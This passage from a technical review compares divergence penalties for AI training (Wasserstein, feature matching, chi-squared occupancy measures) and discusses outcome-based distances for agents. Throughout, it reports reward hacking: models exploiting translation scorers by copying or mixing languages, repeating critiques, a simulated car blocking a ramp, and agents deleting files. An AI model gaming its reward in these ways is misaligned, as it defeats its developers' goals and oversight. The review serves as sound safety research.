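The rewording model needs a limit of 0.12, but that limit would let another model reverse 43% of its instructions. Reducing the limit to 0.00028 would keep reversals to one in 1,000, but then a model could reword only about one answer in 430, and the tolerance for paraphrase would be gone. The comparison is rough because the distances come from different encoders, but a better encoder would have to change them by orders of magnitude to resolve this conflict. For code, L also grows with the length of the program, so no single value covers all programs.

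Developers could satisfy the condition with L = 1 by adding |h(x) − h(y)| to the distance. But they would then need a harm score for every text, and with that score they could limit harm directly.

### Wasserstein Policy Regularization

*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses the Wasserstein distance, a transport distance, in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its motivating example has a four-word vocabulary: cat, kitten, dog and table. Shown a picture of a small cat, the reference policy answers "cat", one trained policy answers "kitten" and another answers "table". If each policy puts all its probability on its answer, KL from the reference is infinite for both trained policies, and Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.69 for both. If "kitten" lies 0.2 units from "cat" and "table" lies one unit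 away, the Wasserstein distances are 0.2 and 1.

The method turns this distance into a penalty on each token:

1. Before training, measure the Euclidean distance C from each token's embedding to those of its 512 nearest neighbours, using the reference model's own token embeddings. Treat all other pairs as infinitely far apart.
2. At each position in a generated answer, take the next-token probabilities of the trained model and of the reference. Keep the 128 likeliest tokens from each, plus the token actually sampled, and pool the remaining probability in a dummy token.
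3. Run Sinkhorn's algorithm with C as the cost, the trained model's tokens as rows and the reference's as columns. Set the amount of smoothing, ε, to 0.01 and write λ for 1/ε. Call the final scaling factor of row i uᵢ.
4. Compute φᵢ = (1/λ) ln uᵢ. Apart from a constant, this is how fast the smoothed distance would grow if the trained model gave token i more probability.
5. Subtract β · φ for the sampled token from the reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty, and update the model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

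The paper prints the formula in step 4 with a minus sign, but its own derivation defines u as exp(λφ), which gives a plus.

The two truncations, in steps 1 and 2, make the method practical, because without them each Sinkhorn pass would process every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Compared with a KL penalty, the truncated method increased the time for 1,000 training steps from 4.48 to 4.59 hours and peak memory from 64 to 79 gigabytes. The number of passes matters more than this overhead, because halving the passes from ten to five cut the method's win rate against a KL-trained model from 0.61 to 0.33.

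In the main experiments, the researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer users in dialogue. GPT-4o compared pairs of outputs on 50 test prompts, and the researchers repeated this five times. The table shows how often each method won against the supervised reference model and against the model trained with the usual KL penalty.

| Penalty | Summaries: against reference | Summaries: against KL | Dialogue: against reference | Dialogue: against KL |
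|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(trained‖reference) | 0.848 | | 0.828 | |
| KL(reference‖trained) | 0.316 | 0.040 | 0.808 | 0.564 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.540 | 0.204 | 0.744 | 0.424 |
| α-divergence (α = 0.5) | 0.724 | 0.304 | 0.792 | 0.524 |
| Total variation | 0.364 | 0.052 | 0.748 | 0.376 |
| Chi-squared | 0.904 | 0.540 | 0.796 | 0.344 |
| Wasserstein | 0.924 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.616 |

The Wasserstein penalty did best in every column. Its lead was smaller with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma, where the Wasserstein-trained model won 53.2% of comparisons with the KL-trained one. With about 250 comparisons, sampling error alone is around three percentage points, so the two could be equally good. On programming problems, the share solved at the first attempt rose from 8.3% to 8.8%.

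These results provide little evidence about how well the penalty controls distance. Na and colleagues tuned β separately for each method and reported the best model, so they did not compare the methods at equal distances from the reference. The Wasserstein and KL penalties were also strongly correlated during training (0.917). Their correlations with BERTScore, which compares two texts through their token embeddings, were weak: 0.216 and 0.173 on summaries, and 0.175 and 0.017 on dialogue.

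The method also compares next-token distributions rather than whole answers, so it can measure how similar "couch" is to "sofa", but not how similar two sentences are. If the reference would begin a warning with "Never add ammonia" and the trained model begins with "Keep ammonia away", the penalty depends on the distance between "Never" and "Keep". Because the distances between tokens are fixed, replacing "never" with "then" is penalised the same in a soup recipe as in advice about bleach.

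A plain Wasserstein distance also removes KL's absolute protection against tokens that the reference model would never produce. KL penalizes these tokens infinitely, but the Wasserstein penalty for a token can't exceed the greatest distance between two embeddings, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. Na and colleagues consider the finite penalty an advantage because it keeps training stable.

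None of the experiments measured toxicity, refusal or any other aspect of safety, and none tested for over-optimisation. The dialogue data included human preferences about harmlessness, but GPT-4o was asked only which response was more helpful. The other tests covered summary quality, general instruction-following and code.

### Rewards for resembling a reference text

Other methods compare whole passages, usually by rewarding a model for similarity to a given text. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), the reward is the cosine similarity between a small model's output and a stronger model's answer to the same prompt. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) uses BERTScore against reference answers as one of four rewards.

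Rewarding a model for similarity to one human text at a time does not teach it to reproduce the distribution of human texts. Suppose half of all people give an answer with the embedding (1, 0) and half give one with the embedding (0, 1). Each of these answers has an average cosine similarity of 0.5 to the human references. A vague answer halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to every reference, so it earns the highest reward even though nobody writes it.

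Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, avoid this by also penalising similarity among the model's own samples. Their method draws several continuations of a passage, eight tokens long, and runs them and the reference continuation through a frozen copy of the starting model. The internal activations at three depths form a feature vector f for each continuation. In the basic version, sample j out of n then earns

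2 fⱼ · f_ref − (2/(n − 1)) · Σ fⱼ · fₖ, summed over the other samples k.

Training on this reward reduces the squared distance between the average features of the model's continuations and those of the reference continuations. In the example, a model that gives each human answer half the time has a distance of zero, and one that always gives the vague answer has a distance of 0.086.

A model can still match the human average without ever giving a human answer. With a third coordinate, the human answers lie at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A model that alternates between (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.71) has the same average, (0.5, 0.5, 0), so its distance is zero. Jelassi and colleagues hypothesise that their features are rich enough to nearly rule this out.

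*Calibrating Generative Models to Feature Distributions with MMD Finetuning* (2026) instead matches the whole distribution of features, using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its loss has the same two parts, one that draws samples towards the target and one that keeps samples apart from each other. *Representation-Space MMD for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies MMD to token features, but notes that matching them has not been shown to fix the distribution of whole texts.

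Jelassi and colleagues compared their method with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning on a task score (passing unit tests for code, BLEU for translation). Cross-entropy on held-out text equals KL(P‖Q) plus a constant, where P is the distribution of the reference data and Q is the model's, so their results include both a token-probability measure and a semantic one. For both, lower values mean a closer match.

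| | Code: accuracy | Code: cross-entropy | Code: feature distance | Translation: quality | Translation: cross-entropy | Translation: feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.484 | 0.338 | 0.361 | 0.644 | 1.870 | 0.637 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.483 | 0.289 | 0.315 | 0.717 | 1.782 | 0.690 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.535 | 0.774 | 0.442 | 0.697 | 2.454 | 0.641 |
| Feature matching | 0.548 | 0.207 | 0.258 | 0.725 | 1.670 | 0.578 |

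Feature matching gave the best result in every column, including cross-entropy, which supervised fine-tuning minimises directly. On code, cross-entropy and feature distance rank the four models identically. On translation, supervised fine-tuning had the second-best cross-entropy but the worst feature distance. Its translations were the second best, so cross-entropy was the better guide to quality in that case.

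The success of feature matching does not show that the features capture meaning. Performance fell only modestly when the frozen network had random weights, and a network with 7 billion parameters did about as well as the default one with 1.5 billion. Na and colleagues similarly gained nothing from using a larger model's token embeddings to train Gemma-2B.

### Exploiting the encoder

The encoder tests described earlier used edits that were not chosen to exploit the encoder's errors. Training, however, favors text that exploits them, because it reinforces any text that earns a high reward, even if the text scores well only because of an encoder error. The same pressure applies to a penalty, since the easiest way to gain reward is to produce harmful text that the encoder places near harmless text.

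Machine translation provides the clearest evidence. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, studied MetricX, a neural network that reads a sentence and its translation and predicts a quality score from −25 to 0. They scored several outputs for an English sentence that a model was supposed to translate into Chinese:

| Output | MetricX score |
|---|---|
| The model's own Chinese translation, written out twice | −2.91 |
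| A Korean translation | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with added content | −2.05 |

All four scores are near the top of the scale. Models trained on such scores learned, for some language pairs, to repeat the source sentence, which MetricX rated as perfect. MetricX predicts quality ratings rather than measuring embedding distance, but one of the fixes did use embeddings. It rewarded translations whose words had embeddings close to those of the source words. Copied words match themselves, so this encouraged sentences that mixed languages. The researchers then added software to detect such mixtures and gave the lowest score to any output in the wrong language.

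Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem when they used cosine similarity as the reward in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese, and it often mixed the two languages when the reward didn't include a separate language check. Removing the check from a reward that combined similarity with BLEU lowered the final similarity from 0.618 to 0.231. These figures don't show that the encoder gave mixed text high scores, since that should have kept the similarity high.

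With the check, the similarity-trained model scored 47.0 on a Chinese reading test, compared with 41.8 for a model fine-tuned on the same data. Semantic training may explain the higher score, but so may the similarity-trained model's learning rate, which was a fortieth of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model translated better, winning 59% of comparisons to the similarity-trained model's 34%.

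A very high similarity score can be a warning sign. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Bahja and colleagues, 2025), a sentence encoder rewarded stories for resembling the style of a famous novelist. A score of 1, the maximum, meant that a story was at least as similar to the novelist's work as the most similar quarter of same-author text pairs are to each other. The model trained to imitate Jane Austen averaged 0.984, so the encoder rated its stories as closer to Austen than many pairs of texts by the same author are to each other. This may reflect real skill or features that the encoder overvalues. The study can't settle which, because the same encoder gave both the reward and the final score, and there was no human evaluation. The researchers acknowledge that the encoder may partly respond to shared vocabulary and that training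 on only 50 plots can encourage repeated openings.

A model can exploit a reward for similarity to human text even when the reward doesn't use an encoder. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques and rewarded for covering the points in human critiques. It produced far too many points. When the reward also penalised irrelevant points, the model eventually repeated the same critique, and its reward rose while the accuracy of its final judgments fell.

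Agent designers now try to block this in advance. *Dejavu* (2025) warns that a robot rewarded when its camera view resembles the target could find a similar pose and vibrate in place, so the paper adds a penalty for idling. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) gives credit for matching each step of a successful attempt only once and in order, so repeating a step earns nothing.

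Several of these projects, including the role-playing, translation-scoring and literary-style systems, kept a KL penalty alongside the semantic reward. A strict KL limit would still bound how much training can increase an event's probability, regardless of the encoder's errors. It would also restrict rewording as tightly as before, since adding a semantic limit can only rule out more models.

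## Distance in consequences

When a system acts over many steps, the harm is often in the situations its actions lead to. Two systems can choose almost the same actions at every step and still end up in very different situations, or take different routes to the same result.

### How small differences add up

Suppose an agent works for 200 steps and could do something irreversible at any of them, such as deleting the only copy of a database. The reference policy does this with a probability of 0.1% per step and the trained agent with a probability of 1%. At each step, KL(agent‖reference) is

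0.01 · ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats.

The probability of completing all 200 steps without the deletion is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%, for the reference and 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, for the agent, so the reference loses the database in 18% of runs and the agent in 87%.

Total KL reflects the danger better than KL per step. If the two policies behave identically after the deletion, they differ for about 87 steps on average, which adds up to 1.2 nats.

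A mistake can also lead a model into situations it wasn't trained on. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, note that the error of a model trained to imitate an expert can grow with the square of the number of steps. If the model goes wrong with a small probability ε at each of T steps and never recovers, a mistake at step t spoils the remaining T − t steps. The expected number of spoiled steps is about εT²/2, so doubling the length of a task quadruples that number.

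### The occupancy measure

An occupancy measure gives the share of time that a policy spends in each situation s while taking each action a:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ · 1[sₜ = s and aₜ = a].

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds at step t and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one.

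In the database example, with equal weight on all 200 steps, the reference spends 9% of its time in the situation "database deleted" and the agent spends 57%. The KL divergence between these two distributions of situations is 0.70 nats, while the average KL between the actions is only 0.006 nats per step.

A policy's average reward is the sum, over all pairs of situation and action, of the occupancy measure μ(s, a) times the reward for that pair. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore get the same average from every reward function that depends only on the recorded situation and action, including a measure of harm that nobody has thought of.

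### A guarantee for an imperfect reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses occupancy measures to limit reward hacking. It assumes that developers can't write down the true reward, so they train on a proxy instead. The proxy has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. Reward hacking occurs when a system trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

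Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, each in standard deviations of its own reward under that policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the trained policy's occupancy measure from the reference policy's.

Suppose r is 0.6 and χ² is 1, so the subtracted term is 0.8. If the proxy rises by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.17. If the proxy rises by 0.5, the bound is −0.5, so the true reward may fall.

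The proof rescales both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then splits the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference times √χ². The remainder can therefore raise the average proxy reward by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ², and any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

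This inequality requires only a finite standard deviation, whereas the earlier KL bound on average scores assumed a normal distribution. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where the average score rose sharply while the KL divergence stayed close to zero, the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

The theorem applies only if the trained policy never takes an action in a situation where the reference policy would never take it. It also doesn't guarantee improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards, but the theorem gives no policy a bound above zero.

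### Why averaging over actions fails

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee a true improvement. The result covers any f-divergence between those distributions, averaged over the run and rescaled by any fixed increasing function.

In one counterexample, the reference policy moves from a good situation to a permanently bad one with a small probability per step, and another policy does so with twice that probability. The proxy wrongly favours the bad situation. As the reference policy's probability shrinks and the discount factor approaches 1, the average action divergence between the policies approaches zero. However, the bad situation still takes up about two thirds of the time spent in the two situations under the other policy, compared with half under the reference. For any penalty on the average action divergence, there is a version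 of the example in which the proxy gain outweighs the penalty.

The counterexample depends on averaging. By the data-processing inequality, the discounted sum of the action KL over a run is at least as large as the KL between the occupancy measures. Limiting this sum therefore limits how far the situations can shift, which supports Cohen and colleagues' advice to track total KL. But the sum also counts harmless differences in route, so it can be large even when two policies spend their time in the same situations.

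### Estimating the divergence

Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly in a complex environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a discriminator, a network trained to tell two sources apart. Their algorithm, ORPO, repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and collect situation-action pairs from both.
2. Train the discriminator d to tell which policy each pair came from. After perfect training, d(s, a) equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two occupancy measures.
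3. Estimate χ² by averaging e^d − 1 over the current policy's pairs.
4. Subtract λ(e^d − 1)/√χ² from the proxy reward for each pair, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
5. Update the policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards.

The KL version subtracts λd instead, so it penalises greatly amplified situations much less. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues cap the penalty and trim the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating χ². These precautions reduce the penalty's sensitivity to rare but greatly amplified events, and that sensitivity is the main reason to use χ².

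The estimate also depends on how well the discriminator is trained. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that ORPO's discriminator received too few updates, so trained policies still visited state-action pairs that the reference never reached. Training the discriminator more reduced these visits. In two environments the discriminator detected no such pairs, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed them.

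Liu and colleagues propose training against the worst reward function that has an assumed correlation r with the proxy. This improved worst-case performance over ORPO, but the developer still has to choose r without knowing the true reward. They used values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control, and they know of no principled way to choose.

### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO in four simulated environments and compared KL with chi-squared in a fifth, chat.

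| Environment | Task | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Drive some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway | Average speed | Short journeys |
| Pandemic | Set the level of lockdown | Leaves out political costs | Includes political costs |
| Glucose | Give insulin to a simulated patient | Favours cheap treatment | The patient's health |
| Chat | Answer one prompt | Score from a small reward model | Score from a much larger one |
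| Tomatoes | Water plants in a grid | Plants that appear watered | Plants actually watered |

All five proxies led to reward hacking when there was no penalty. In the traffic simulation, a car stopped permanently on the ramp, which let the highway traffic move fast but left the cars behind it stuck. The next table shows the true reward, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat | Tomatoes |
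|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | | 9.17 |
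| KL, situations only | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared, situations only | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | | 9.07 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | | 8.54 |

The benefit of comparing situations as well as actions is clearest in glucose control. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse to −599 but did no better than the reference. A chi-squared penalty on situations and actions reached −47.6, close to the result of training on the true reward. A KL penalty on situations and actions reached −48.9, so nearly all of the gain came from comparing situations rather than from the choice of divergence.

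The other results are more mixed. In traffic, penalties on actions already worked well, and the chi-squared penalty on situations alone did worse. In the pandemic simulation, even the best penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap between the reference and training on the true reward. Chi-squared had its clearest advantage over KL in the tomato environment.

Each penalised result is the median of five runs at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer couldn't choose the strength this way, because the true reward would be unknown. The results depend on the strength chosen. With the chi-squared penalty on situations and actions, a quarter of the best strength gave −54.35 in traffic, almost as bad as no penalty. In glucose control, five times the best strength gave −113.3, worse than the reference.

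In single-turn chat, the prompts come from a fixed set, so the model affects only its reply. This makes the action and occupancy divergences equal, so the experiment compared only KL with chi-squared. The true rewards were close, at 16.81 and 16.94. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained models with the starting model, the median win rate was 51.5% with KL and 52.8% with chi-squared. However, one of the five KL runs won only 11.9% of comparisons, while all five chi-squared runs won at least 52.0%. The main benefit of chi-squared was therefore consistency, although each method had only five runs.

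### When good behaviour is also far away

A penalty on distance also discourages useful changes. Suppose the reference policy has a proxy reward of 10, an excellent policy has a reward of 14 at distance 2 from the reference, and a policy that exploits the proxy has a reward of 30 at distance 4. After the penalty, the excellent policy scores higher than the exploiting one only if the penalty per unit of distance is above 8, and higher than the reference only if it is below 2, so no penalty strength gives the excellent policy the highest score.

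*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) looked for this problem in four small grid environments. For each of ten training runs, the paper checked whether any penalty strength would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe reference and a reward-hacking policy. The table shows how often such a penalty strength existed. The ranges cover two ways of turning learned values into action probabilities.

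| Environment | Chi-squared (square root) | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0–60% | 0–40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 40–100% | 50–100% |
| Tomato Watering | 0–30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% |

The test compared only three fixed policies, so a system trained under the penalty might still find a smaller improvement. The choice of reference also helps explain why Laidlaw and colleagues got good results in their tomato environment. Their reference policy was trained on the true reward and had a 10% chance of taking a random action, so good behaviour was already close to it.

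### What counts as a situation for a language agent

In glucose control, a few measurements describe the situation. For a language agent, the description could be the transcript so far, the state of the software it has changed, or what a user does next.

Most research uses the transcript. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), for example, treats the whole dialogue as the situation and the user's reply as the environment's response. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024), Shi, Yuan and colleagues applied an occupancy penalty to agents that shop on a simulated website or do household tasks in a text-based world. The environment responds to a given action with the same probabilities whichever model acts, so these probabilities cancel when the method divides one occupancy measure by the other. Only the ratios of action probabilities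 remain, with more weight on early actions.

Because of this cancellation, if the situation is the full transcript, which has only one possible history, the KL between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the KL between actions. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for text generation without outside input, and the same cancellation extends it to tools and users that respond unpredictably. They expect occupancy and action divergences to differ once developers train models over many turns or with tools, but for KL this happens only if the description of the situation groups together transcripts with the same consequences.

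An encoder can group similar transcripts. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng et al., 2025) embedded the transcripts of agents that fix software bugs. Transcripts from a student model and the expert it imitated moved further apart as the runs went on. This supports the concern about compounding errors, but an agent's writing style can also change a transcript's embedding.

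An agent's effects on a database can be described more directly. In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built replicas of Slack, Box, Google Calendar and the project-management tool Linear. Their program records the database before and after a task and lists every row the agent added, deleted or modified. Except in fields such as timestamps, any change the task doesn't call for counts as a side effect, and the agent fails the task.

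In one task, the agent must find two copies of a document and delete the one in the wrong folder. The commands for deleting the right copy and the wrong copy could differ only in a file number, so their embeddings would be nearly the same, but a list of the resulting changes shows which file was deleted. Deleting the right copy with a different series of commands gives the same list. Pysklo and colleagues use these lists to score tasks. Comparing how often people and an agent make each kind of change would give an outcome distance.

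Outcomes can also reveal harm that isn't visible in the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes 11 tasks in which a routine command has destructive side effects. In one, a formatting command rewrote two source files and deleted two documentation files. A Claude agent restored the files after seeing a summary of the changes, but in another task an agent accepted unwanted settings changes because they looked intended. An outcome distance would miss such damage if the reference policy ran the same command and lost the same files.

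In conversation, the outcome includes how the user responds. Training on simulated conversations exposes a model to some of those responses, but it doesn't fix a flawed reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model trained with simulated users learned some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once.

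None of these agent projects trained a tool-using model with a penalty on the distance between outcomes. The evidence that such a penalty reduces reward hacking still comes from environments such as the traffic and glucose simulations.

### Observing and describing outcomes

Someone has to run or simulate an agent's actions to learn their consequences. Running them in a real system risks the damage that the distance is supposed to prevent. *Planarian* (2026) argues for restoring both local and remote systems after a mistake, but restoring a database doesn't undo an email that someone has already read. Replicas of real systems avoid this risk, but they cover only the services and responses that their developers have built.

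Language models can simulate users and software, but they make errors. *ISE* (2026) warns that simulated users drift out of their role and that simulated software reports things that never happened. It therefore runs each command on a real operating system and records the resulting errors and files. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains models to predict how an environment will respond, and had to stop them from raising their scores by praising themselves.

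The description of an outcome can also leave out important details. *When Privileged Guidance Misaligns* (2026) matched agents' positions in simulated household tasks to points in successful runs, then replayed the rest of those runs. Matching by history succeeded in 792 of 800 cases. Some of the failures occurred because similar observations did not show whether the agent was already carrying the object it needed. Matching by a structured record of the task succeeded in all 781 cases.

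Even an accurate record of the final state may miss some consequences. An agent that sends a password file to a stranger can leave every local file unchanged, so the description must include the message. Any label for the message, such as "harmful", reintroduces classifier error.

Consequences that take a long time to appear are harder to include. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Laidlaw and colleagues used in their non-chat environments, a situation 500 steps ahead has less than 1% of the weight of the first. Effects that appear after the run ends don't count at all.

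Measuring distance from human outcomes also requires people to do the same tasks in the same environment, enough times to show how much their results vary. Laidlaw and colleagues used stand-ins instead. Their traffic reference was a network that imitated a standard mathematical model of human driving, and their glucose reference imitated an automatic insulin controller.
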